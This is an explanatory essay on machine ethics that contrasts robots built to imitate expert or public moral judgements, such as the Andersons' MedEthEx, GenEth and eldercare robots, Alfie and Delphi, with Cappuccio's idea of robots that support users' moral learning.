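# Machine ethics as a design discipline: robots that imitate human moral decisions and robots that support human moral learning

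## Two aims for an ethical robot

Machine ethics is the study of how to design machines that behave ethically. It differs from the ethics of how people use machines, which covers issues such as hacking and software piracy. Its questions arise wherever a machine acts with some independence among people, even in everyday situations. Suppose a home robot brings a midday tablet to an older woman who is competent to make her own medical decisions, and she refuses it. In *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson (2010) describe how they programmed a small humanoid robot, Nao, for a similar situation. It carries medicine to a patient, repeats the reminder, and e-mails an overseer (typically a doctor) when a missed dose could do real harm.

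The refusal raises two design questions. The first is what the robot should do next. If it accepts her answer, it respects her choice but perhaps lets her come to harm. If it asks again every ten minutes, it protects her health for a while but ends up nagging her. Someone has to decide in advance when the robot should stop asking, or give it a way to work that out. The second question is how the robot should affect the woman's own decision-making. She may have some version of this exchange every day for years, and it could leave her better or worse at making such choices. Asking for her reasons, or reminding her of what she had said about wanting to stay well, might sharpen her judgement, while wearing her down might leave her in the habit of accepting whatever a machine gives her.

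In 2020, Massimiliano Cappuccio, a researcher at UNSW Canberra, proposed in the UNSW news article *To the future* that people should treat their dealings with robots as an opportunity for "human betterment and moral learning" instead of building robots that "imitate our ethical decision-making processes". In the imitation approach, designers aim for a robot that reaches the moral decisions that people, or moral experts, would reach. In the moral-learning approach, they design the interaction to improve the user's moral awareness, habits or character. Cappuccio and colleagues (2021) called their version of the moral-learning approach Virtuous Robotics in *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?*.

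Part of Cappuccio's case in the UNSW article is that robots are not always intelligent enough to make the best ethical choice for someone, though they can still help by reminding, coaching or encouraging. That reason would no longer apply if robots became good enough. Another reason would still apply, which is that a person who hands a choice over gets no practice in making it.

The two aims overlap. Anderson and Anderson, who wanted robots to imitate human moral decisions, end their article with the hope that interacting with an ethical robot might someday inspire people to behave more ethically. And a designer who wants a robot to support moral learning must still decide what the robot should do. A robot coach has to speak up at some moments and keep quiet at others, and choosing those moments requires a view of good conduct.

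### How the field began

Discussions of robot ethics usually start with Isaac Asimov's science fiction stories of the 1940s, which gave robots three laws: a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders; and it must protect its own existence. Each law yields to the ones before it. The laws make a poor specification for a real robot. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor (2009) points out that the clause about inaction might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or a robot assistant to block any of its owner's plans that carried a risk. On a strict reading, the first law would also forbid a robot to accept the woman's refusal of her tablet if missing it would harm her.

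*A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) opens with Asimov and his three laws. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the term "machine ethics" to that article. The Andersons' timeline credits the term to the writer J. Storrs Hall in 2000, but Waldrop used it thirteen years earlier.

A research community formed in 2005, when the AAAI, a scholarly association for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics. In their abstract, the organisers complained that earlier work had looked mostly at whether people used technology responsibly, and said it was time to add an ethical dimension to at least some machines. The programme (AAAI 2005) included a utilitarian household robot, a paper on deontological machine ethics, and one called *Technological Artifacts as Moral Carriers and Mediators*, so the meeting also covered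 the moral influence of objects on people. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* followed in 2008, and Anderson and Anderson's edited volume *Machine Ethics* in 2011. In their introduction, the Andersons note that even a home robot that offers to remind someone about a favourite television show has made a promise, which may later conflict with a more important duty.

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work, and selected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They included only papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and either implemented a system or specified one in enough detail to build. Those criteria favour the imitation approach because they require the ethics to be inside the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins set the same boundary when they define machine ethics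 as the study of the computer "as a moral entity". A robot that improves its user without any moral reasoning of its own would fall outside that definition, although it fits within the broader one.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, introduced the terms that most later writers use. He classifies machines by how much their internal workings involve ethics.

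An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

An *implicit ethical agent* is designed with ethical considerations in mind, usually safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and caps daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Neither contains anything like a moral principle. Implicit agents can also be unethical, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

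An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's examples are Asimov's fictional robots, which consult their laws before acting, and a hypothetical relief robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane.

A *full ethical agent* makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

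Moor thought designers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too much to hope for, at least for the time being, and implicit ones were "too little". He proposed testing whether a machine had reached the explicit level by asking it to justify its decisions. Its answers could also be compared with human answers, but a match is weaker evidence because humans so often disagree about ethics. A medicine dispenser with a timer and a lock is an implicit agent in this scheme. The Andersons' robot, which used an ethical principle to choose among a handful of options, is a very narrow attempt at an explicit one.

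Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines an agent, and that one can reasonably doubt whether an autopilot is one. A second limitation, which matters more for the moral-learning approach, is that Moor's scale ranks machines by what happens inside them and does not measure their effects on the people around them. The watch is on the lowest rung, for example, although of all Moor's examples it is the one that changes its owner's habits.

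### Consequences, duties and character

Designing either sort of robot requires some account of what acting well is. Moral philosophy has three main kinds of account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) distinguishes using the example of someone who plainly needs help. On all three accounts, one should help, but for different reasons. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximises well-being. A deontologist will point to a moral rule, such as doing as you would be done by. A virtue ethicist will say that helping would be charitable or benevolent.

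Consequentialism is the view that moral rightness depends only on consequences. Utilitarianism is its best-known form. The relevant consequences may be those of the act itself or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, those of something related to it, such as the motive behind it or a general rule. For the refused tablet, a consequentialist designer would compare the likely results of insisting and of giving way, including her annoyance. The theory appeals to programmers because it looks like arithmetic. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham proposed adding up the pleasure of everyone affected and subtracting the displeasure. Anderson and Anderson take this as proof that a plausible ethical theory can, in principle, run on a computer. They also note the standard objection that this calculation can favour sacrificing one person for the majority.

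Deontology takes its name from the Greek word for duty. It guides choices by what morality requires, forbids or permits, and is opposed to consequentialism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). A deontologist might hold that a robot must respect a competent adult's refusal even if overruling her would make her healthier.

The central question in virtue ethics is what sort of person to be. Virtue ethicists treat honesty, courage or generosity as basic, whereas a consequentialist would define them as traits that produce good results and a deontologist as traits of people who reliably do their duty. All three theories have room for virtues, rules and consequences, but they differ on which comes first. In the case of the tablet, a virtue ethicist would ask how a patient and considerate carer would respond, and also what the woman's own response shows about her,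 such as stubbornness or a reasonable independence.

According to the UNSW article, most roboticists who design for ethics use only consequentialist or deontological principles. These theories rank or forbid actions, so they are easier to code into a machine that must output an action. Virtue ethics describes an admirable person, which is much harder to turn into software. Cappuccio's proposal avoids this difficulty by applying virtue ethics to the user, who has a character to form.

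### Habituation and practical wisdom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in characteristic ways, and for characteristic reasons. Virtue in this sense requires more than good behaviour, so a shopkeeper who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught does not have the virtue of honesty. Honesty also does not require blurting out every truth.

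Character of this kind comes from habituation, the forming of traits through repeated action. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares it to learning a craft, saying that people become builders by building and that "we become just by doing just acts". Repeated action can also form bad traits, just as playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) apply this idea to robots in *Sympathy for Dolores*. They argue that someone who repeatedly abuses a social robot (one built to interact through speech, gesture or other social cues) cultivates vices, whether or not the robot feels anything.

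Aristotle also sets a difficult test for any robot that prompts people to behave well. He observes that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's suggestion without being a grammarian. Virtue requires more than skill in grammar does. The agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. So the woman who takes her tablet because the robot asked has done the right thing but has not yet shown temperance or good sense. In the same chapter, however, Aristotle insists that nobody becomes good without doing good acts. He mocks those who prefer to theorise, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing they are told. A robot's prompt may therefore help a virtue begin, but the virtue will develop further only if the person comes to act without the prompt and for her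 own reasons.

Those reasons require practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which means understanding what is good and how to act on it in a particular situation. A kind child and a kind adult may both mean well, but the child more often gets it wrong because the child doesn't know what will help. Practical wisdom generally takes life experience, and it includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* describes two stages of moral development. Children first acquire good habits, and as their reason matures they acquire practical wisdom, which completes the low-grade virtue they already have.

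This is also a problem for the imitation approach. Aristotle held that no set of rules, however complicated, could solve every practical problem, because circumstances vary too much. If he was right, nobody can write down practical wisdom in full and install it in a robot. He did think some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong, so a short rulebook for a limited range of cases is still possible. The Andersons rely on roughly this possibility when they confine their robot to a narrow domain where most ethicists agree. They hold that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree.

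### Agency, decisions and effects on users

People who argue about ethical robots often conflate three questions: whether a robot can be a moral agent, whether it should make moral decisions, and whether it changes the people who use it.

Whether a robot can be a moral agent depends heavily on how the term is defined. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Kenneth Himma holds that a moral agent must be conscious and able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Moor is less demanding. He argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and that a robot might likewise make good ethical decisions if it has the right information and processes it acceptably. The term "artificial moral agent" is usually used in a less demanding sense, for a machine that makes moral decisions without a human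 deciding in real time, and such a machine need not be morally responsible for anything.

Even if a machine can make a decision well, people may still have good reason to make it themselves. Moor imagines a robot perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, and says she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose it herself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog, for example, works among frail people whom it could hurt, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics.

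A robot's influence on its users is a separate issue. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald deny that existing social robots are sentient or have rights, but hold that the habits people form when interacting with them shape character. So even someone who thinks robots will never be moral agents and should make no morally important decisions has good reason to worry about how they affect the people who live with them.

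A third option, besides imitation and moral learning, is a robot that is merely safe and leaves moral decisions to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point to lift doors with sensors and lawnmowers with guards, which prevent harm without moral reasoning. A merely safe medicine robot might offer the tablet once, make a double dose impossible, and log the refusal for a nurse, who would decide whether to telephone. Tolmeijer and colleagues caution that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. Whoever programs the robot to ask only once has already weighed the woman's health against her independence. The robot will also shape her habits over the years, whether or not anyone planned for it. If it keeps track of every dose, she may stop doing so herself.

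## A care robot that learned a principle from ethicists

The most fully worked-out attempt to have a robot copy the moral judgement of experts rather than ordinary people comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson objects to researchers who try to reproduce human values in machines, because "We are not ideal beings!" She would rather rely on ethicists, who she thinks have an expertise that other people lack.

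The Andersons named their first program Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, because it carried out his utilitarian calculation. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, the user rates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The team soon gave up utilitarianism over the objection that it can justify sacrificing one person for the majority, but they kept scoring actions with small whole numbers.

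### Duties that can conflict

They turned from Bentham to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties. Each one binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in that situation. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm, and improving oneself. His only advice for when two of them conflict was to use intuition. The Andersons thought this would let people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do, and it gives a programmer no procedure to implement.

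The Andersons needed a rule for settling conflicts, and took their method for finding one from the political philosopher John Rawls. In this method, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person starts from firm judgements about particular cases, generalises them into a principle, tests it on further cases, and adjusts either the principle or the judgements until they fit together. In the Andersons' version, ethicists supply the judgements and a machine-learning program generalises them. When a new case conflicts with the learned principle, the program usually changes the principle, whereas a person using Rawls's method might decide that the principle was right and their first reaction to the case was wrong.

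They tried this out on a medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Their program, MedEthEx, gave advice, and a human still made the decision. It used three duties from a standard medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: nonmaleficence (preventing harm to the patient), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for the patient's autonomy.

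Each action gets a score for each duty. On harm, +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm, −2 that it will probably allow preventable severe harm, and 0 that no harm is at stake. Benefit is scored the same way. On autonomy, trying again always gets −1, while accepting the refusal gets +2 if the worker believes that the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be sufficiently free of both outside pressure and inner obstacles such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

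Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases. In the table below, each set of scores lists harm, benefit and autonomy in that order. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
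| Medication that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because (his doctor believes) he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

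The "better action" in each row came from a book on medical decision-making by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's ethicist. The team assumed the ethicist's views reflected a general consensus.

### What MedEthEx learned

The learning technique, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. MedEthEx received each case twice, once the right way round ("accepting is better than trying again") and once with the actions swapped, as an example of a false statement. It then looked for minimum differences in the three duties that would let in every true example and shut out every false one. It found that action A is better than action B if at least one of these conditions holds, where Δ stands for A's score minus B's:

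- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbenefit ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

The team expressed this in English as the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Anderson and Anderson report in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that the principle gave the correct answer in all 14 possible cases that MedEthEx had not been trained on. They believe that nobody had stated it explicitly before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought.

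The result is neat, but the problem is so small that a medical student could work through every case by hand in a few minutes. There are only 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because the harm and the benefit at stake can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals, whatever the harm or benefit. Under the rule, the worker accepts two of the other nine and challenges seven. The test of the 14 unseen cases relied on the same sources as the training, so it shows that the rule extends one consistent body of opinion, not that a wider group of ethicists shares it.

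The form of the rule is more interesting than its accuracy, because giving each duty a positive weight and adding everything up, as Jeremy did with pleasure, cannot fit the four training cases. With weights *h*, *b* and *a* for harm, benefit and autonomy, the sum gives the right answer for the religious refusal only if 3*a* is greater than 4*h* + 4*b*, so autonomy must outweigh harm and benefit combined. It gives the right answer for the chemotherapy case only if 2*h* + 2*b* is greater than 2*a*, so harm and benefit combined must outweigh autonomy. No positive weights can meet both requirements. The ethicists treated a fully autonomous refusal as different in kind from a muddled one, and a set of separate conditions can express that difference where a weighted sum cannot.

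### From adviser to robot

The woman who refuses her midday tablet is a useful test of the rule. The scores here are illustrative and are not the Andersons'. Suppose that missing the tablet would do her some harm and cost her some benefit, so that trying again scores +1 on both and accepting her refusal scores −1. If she refuses because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, her decision is not fully autonomous. The differences in favour of trying again are then +2 on harm, +2 on benefit and −2 on autonomy, as in the chemotherapy case, and MedEthEx would advise trying again. If she knows what the tablet does and has decided against it, accepting scores +2 on autonomy instead of +1, and MedEthEx would advise accepting her refusal.

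A robot in her home would have trouble finding out those reasons. The Andersons used their learned principle in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take medication, and then in the Nao robot. As they describe it in their 2010 article, the overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these figures to work out how far it is satisfying or violating each duty as time passes. It reminds her again or e-mails the overseer once that becomes the better action under its principle. Reminding her too often, or reporting her too soon, would violate her autonomy.

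In this version, notifying the overseer replaces trying again. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, gives the rule that a later version of the system learned for this choice. Notifying is better than staying quiet if the difference in harm is at least 1, if the difference in benefit is at least 3, or if the differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

Suppose the doctor enters a maximum harm of 2, reached eight hours after a missed dose, and the robot counts harm in whole steps that build up evenly (these figures are again invented). For the first few hours the robot counts no harm and at most repeats its reminder. At four o'clock the harm reaches level 1. Notifying the overseer now scores +1 for preventing harm and staying quiet scores −1, and this difference of 2 is enough for the robot to send its e-mail. If the tablet were a vitamin with no harm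 attached and a maximum benefit of 1, the difference in benefit would never exceed 2, so the robot would accept her refusal and not notify the overseer. This improves on a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals, because the robot's persistence depends on what is at stake.

In MedEthEx, a fully autonomous refusal prevails even when the patient will probably die. But under the robot's rule, any expected harm leads to a notification, no matter how carefully the patient has thought about her refusal. Nothing the overseer enters concerns the patient's reasons, so a confused patient triggers the same e-mail as one who has made up her mind. The Andersons can fairly reply that a notification forces nothing on anyone and brings in a person who can ask her why. Still, the part of the dilemma that took the most moral judgement in the hospital has gone back to a human, and the robot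 only calculates harm and time.

The Andersons imagined a fuller version of EthEl that would apply the same method to a whole day in a care home. It would charge in a corner until its battery was full, then offer to fetch drinks and carry messages. It would drop these errands to find a nurse for a resident in distress, and it would bring one resident his medication at ten o'clock. In this scenario, almost everything the robot does is an ethical choice, including when to recharge, because a flat battery would keep it from its other duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later implemented the approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

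### GenEth and the ethical Turing test

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed range of scores. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds both from scratch in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, describes a case, names the features that matter in it, and says which action is better. GenEth infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. It begins with a rule so general that every action counts as better than every other, then narrows the rule until it excludes all the wrong answers and still covers all the right ones.

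The main example for GenEth is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not take over. GenEth learns from this only to respect the driver's autonomy. In the next case, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Here the car should take over, so the rule gains a condition about staying in lane. When a later case involves a driver speeding towards a hospital, the ethicist adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. After six cases, the rule amounts to keeping the car in its lane, preventing collisions and harm, and stopping the driver from speeding unless it may be to save a life.

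The rule has five alternative conditions for six cases, so it is close to a list of the verdicts it was learned from, with each extended to some similar cases. GenEth may be more useful for its conversation with the ethicist, which draws out distinctions the ethicist might otherwise leave unstated. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to name a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale.

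To check the learned principles, the Andersons devised an "ethical Turing test". Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a human's. In the Andersons' variant, an ethicist and the machine face the same dilemma, and the machine does well if their answers match. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched GenEth's. All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 of the questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

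This figure should be discounted somewhat. One of the five judges was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that judge, agreement falls to 95 answers out of 112, or about 85%, and the lowest rate among the other four was 75%. More seriously, about 60% of the questions were cases that the team had used to train GenEth. Those questions measure whether other ethicists share the verdicts the system was trained on, which is useful to know, but only about 11 questions test whether the learned rule handles new situations. Anderson and Anderson expected to raise the score by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethically relevant features. This might well work, but partly because the new wording would tell the judges what to pay attention to.

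The pattern of disagreement is also awkward for the project. The team originally chose medical dilemmas partly because biomedical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other fields. But the most contested of the four areas in the 2014 test was whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built around. The Andersons reply that nobody is likely to deploy an autonomous system in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer on reminders, rescue and driving. That is reasonable, though the principle in their reminder robot comes from the contested dilemma.

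### Reasons that people can check

The best argument for this design is that people can inspect its reasoning. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, point out that when a robot acts, its designers can identify the condition in the rule that led to the action and trace it back to the cases behind it. If the woman's daughter wants to know why the robot e-mailed the doctor, she can get an answer and dispute it. She might say that the doctor overestimated the harm, or that her mother's case is nothing like that of the man who thought he had no cancer. She could not do this with a neural network that had simply learned from thousands of examples.

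The other safeguard is the restriction to cases on which ethicists agree. The Andersons think that this still leaves many cases, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This seems right for much of a care robot's work. Hardly anybody thinks, for example, that it should ignore a resident in distress to finish handing out drinks. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can at least show whether they see different features in the case, disagree about how strongly a feature is present, or weigh the features differently.

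Susan Anderson has since loosened the restriction. *Towards Moral Machines* records that the Andersons used to oppose machines acting autonomously where lives are at stake, because such decisions are too controversial. She now makes an exception for driverless cars, on the grounds that they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and that the public is more likely to accept them if it has a say in how they behave when a death is unavoidable. Her case may be good, but it rests on overall harm and public acceptance rather than consensus, and it shows how strong the pressure will be to relax the consensus rule whenever a machine promises large benefits.

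Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, doubts that experts in ethics are the right people to set the robot's rule. It is unclear what distinguishes such an expert from anyone else, or how many a system should consult. The three medical duties also omit much of what matters in care, such as dignity, privacy, company and enjoyment, and it is not obvious that anyone can score these and weigh them against each other. Her deeper objection draws on Rawls, whose method the Andersons had borrowed. Rawls also argued that careful, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about ethics because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people's different experiences affect how they weigh values. Misselhorn concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right is especially strong when a decision mostly affects the person making it. Experts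 who decided what matters in an old woman's care without consulting her would be acting paternalistically, even if they all agreed.

Better training cases seem unlikely to answer this. If every ethicist agreed on when a robot should report a missed tablet, the robot would have good evidence about what is reasonable in general, but it would still lack information about how much this particular woman minds being reported.

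It is also unclear how much moral understanding the agreement shows. The Andersons aim only for what Moor called an explicit ethical agent, and they reply to critics that a machine can act correctly and justify its actions without being morally responsible. Even by that standard, people do much of the moral reasoning before the program starts. In the case of the man with the facial growth, the hard part is deciding whether he is depressed or has made peace with his appearance. Once the doctor decides that he is depressed, someone enters +1 instead of +2 for autonomy, and the program only has to subtract. MedEthEx uses questions to help users reach these scores, but the users still have to answer them. With GenEth, the ethicist likewise has to notice that the drive to the hospital involves something new. People therefore supply the practical wisdom in these systems, and the program is roughly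 like Aristotle's speaker who is not yet a grammarian.

These systems can still be useful, just as a checklist helps surgeons without understanding surgery. Work on medical advisers has also continued. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe a later algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. But an 88% match with ethicists is evidence only that a rule is sensible within its narrow domain. It does not show that the machine would recognise a case in which the rule ought to give way.

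### A robot that follows its user's values

Misselhorn proposes a care system that would copy its user's moral judgement, whereas the Andersons' robot in effect copies that of ethicists. The system would act as a "moral avatar", meaning a flexible extension of the user's moral character, and would do what the user would want done, by her own standards.

The design has a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part is a framework of values from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, which lists what human beings need to flourish, such as life, bodily health and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Interviews and focus groups with people who need care would make these values more specific. The learned part is how much each value matters to the individual. During set-up, the system would present everyday scenarios in which values conflict and ask the user to decide,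 for example, how soon it should step in if she has not moved for a while, or whether it should monitor her health all the time and report to a hospital. It would build a profile from her answers and keep adjusting it as she commented on its decisions. She could override the system at any point.

In the tablet case, a woman who had put her independence well above her health might get a single reminder and no e-mail to the doctor. Her neighbour, who worries about having a stroke, might get several reminders and a prompt call. The Andersons' robot would treat the two alike if their prescriptions were the same.

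Misselhorn considers the worry, which she traces to Kant, that people who delegate moral decisions give up part of their autonomy and dignity. She answers that the avatar would decide only when its users could not, and that working through the scenarios exercises their moral judgement. She rejects the suggestion that users should simply operate the robot by remote control, because nobody can instruct a robot to remind them of something they are about to forget. Others hold that care is essentially about dependence and that old people who prize their autonomy have misunderstood it, a view she finds patronising.

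Misselhorn intends the proposal only for people who are physically frail but cognitively unimpaired. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, so the proposal excludes many of the people who most need reminders. The avatar is also only a design and has not been tested, whereas GenEth had a test, though an imperfect one.

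A harder problem is which of the user's judgements the avatar should follow. Suppose the woman said during set-up that staying well mattered more to her than anything else, but today she waves the tablet away because she is tired and cross. If the robot follows her profile, it will press her to take the tablet for the sake of values she is not acting on. If it follows what she says now, the profile has no effect. Continued learning makes this worse, because a system that adjusts to every override could mistake a month of low spirits for a change of values and gradually stop asking. Human friends face the same difficulty and usually deal with it by talking to the person. The avatar's scenarios come close to such a conversation, since they prompt her to think about what she cares about and why. But their purpose is to inform the robot, and a designer in Cappuccio's tradition would want the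 daily exchange over the tablet to keep prompting her to think about her values.

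## Robots that copy the moral judgements of many people

The Andersons take their robots' principles from ethicists. Other researchers use the public's moral judgements instead, because they think, reasonably, that a robot in somebody's home should behave in ways ordinary people would accept.

Chen, Surendran and colleagues, a team from Georgia Tech and Penn State, write in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) that they want robots to follow "human ethical decision-making processes". This is almost exactly the aim that Cappuccio argued against in 2020. To learn more about those processes, they began by surveying people about two situations. In one, an older adult learning to sort pills makes mistakes and gets frustrated. In the other, a child is losing at the board game Connect Four. A deception might keep either of them going. The child's opponent,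 an adult or a robot, could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

The team collected 100 valid responses from the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They invited 30 ethics experts, of whom 22 replied. Members of the public answered yes or no, giving their own opinion. The experts, who could also answer "uncertain", had to apply five theories to each situation: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, virtue ethics and the ethics of care (which centres on the responsibilities that come with relationships).

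In the more serious version, the older adult got half the pill sorting wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. Here respondents were significantly less willing to allow deception about the pills than about the game, both among the public and under every theory except social justice theory. When each person had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were stricter about the pills because a sorting error can do serious harm, while the child risks only frustration.

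That ordering is believable, but a designer can't infer from it whether most people would accept a robot that deceives an older adult about her pills, only that people would accept it less readily than a rigged board game. Some of the expert results also rest on very few people. The team used McNemar's test, which counts only the respondents who answered differently for the two situations. In the exact form of the test, the p-value of 0.03125 for the ethics of care can only come from six such experts whose answers all differed in the same direction.

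The project aimed for an architecture that switches between ethical theories, so that the robot could adapt to its situation while keeping to what people find acceptable. It is not obvious what should make the robot switch. Suppose a utilitarian would tell a white lie to a woman who has mixed up her tablets, and a Kantian would not. A survey of what each theory recommends gives the robot no reason to choose one over the other. The robot could follow the public's answers, but then the theories would contribute very little to the decision.

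### Judgements learned from text

Two situations are also few compared with the thousands a robot will meet. Language models gave researchers access to far more moral opinions, because people often express them in the text that the models learn from.

In *Alfie*, Turan, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a social robot with an animated face. A user asks Alfie a question in a fixed form, such as whether it is okay to do something in a certain context. A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A program called the Moral Choice Machine uses these similarities to calculate a score between −1 and 1. Alfie answers yes if the score is 0.1 or higher, no if it is −0.1 or lower, and is neutral in between. Nobody labelled actions as right or wrong for the program, yet this kind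 of method rates "killing time" as positive and "killing humans" as negative.

Every so often, Alfie asks whether the user agrees with its answer. The team stores the replies and can use the disagreements to retrain it. They wanted a way to correct the scores partly because a Microsoft chatbot had begun posting racist messages after many exchanges with Twitter users. But Alfie's corrections also come from its users, so whether the corrections improve it depends on who the users are. Turan and colleagues gave no accuracy figure and said the scores were hard to evaluate because people do not fully agree about right and wrong.

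Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, came a year later and used explicit teaching on a much larger scale. It is a text system, not a robot. Given a short description of an action, it returns a verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

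The developers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They assembled it from four existing datasets, whose annotators were mainly educated white Americans working online. People gave fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions, because a program generated many of the entries from others. For example, it turned the statement that protecting other people's feelings is kind into the statement that doing so is rude, and marked the new version as one to disagree with.

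Delphi was good at adjusting to context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On 1,000 examples held back from training, human raters accepted its answers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The 2025 article also reports 79.5% for GPT-4. The team concluded that AI systems need to be taught morality explicitly. The comparison with the GPT models is a little unfair, since Delphi was trained on a huge number of questions from the same source as the test. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples.

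The Allen Institute put Delphi online on 14 October 2021. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that people started posting its answers on social media almost immediately. The public demo eventually received more than four million queries. Some of Delphi's answers contained mistakes that a person would rarely make, including answers to questions about committing genocide for the greater good.

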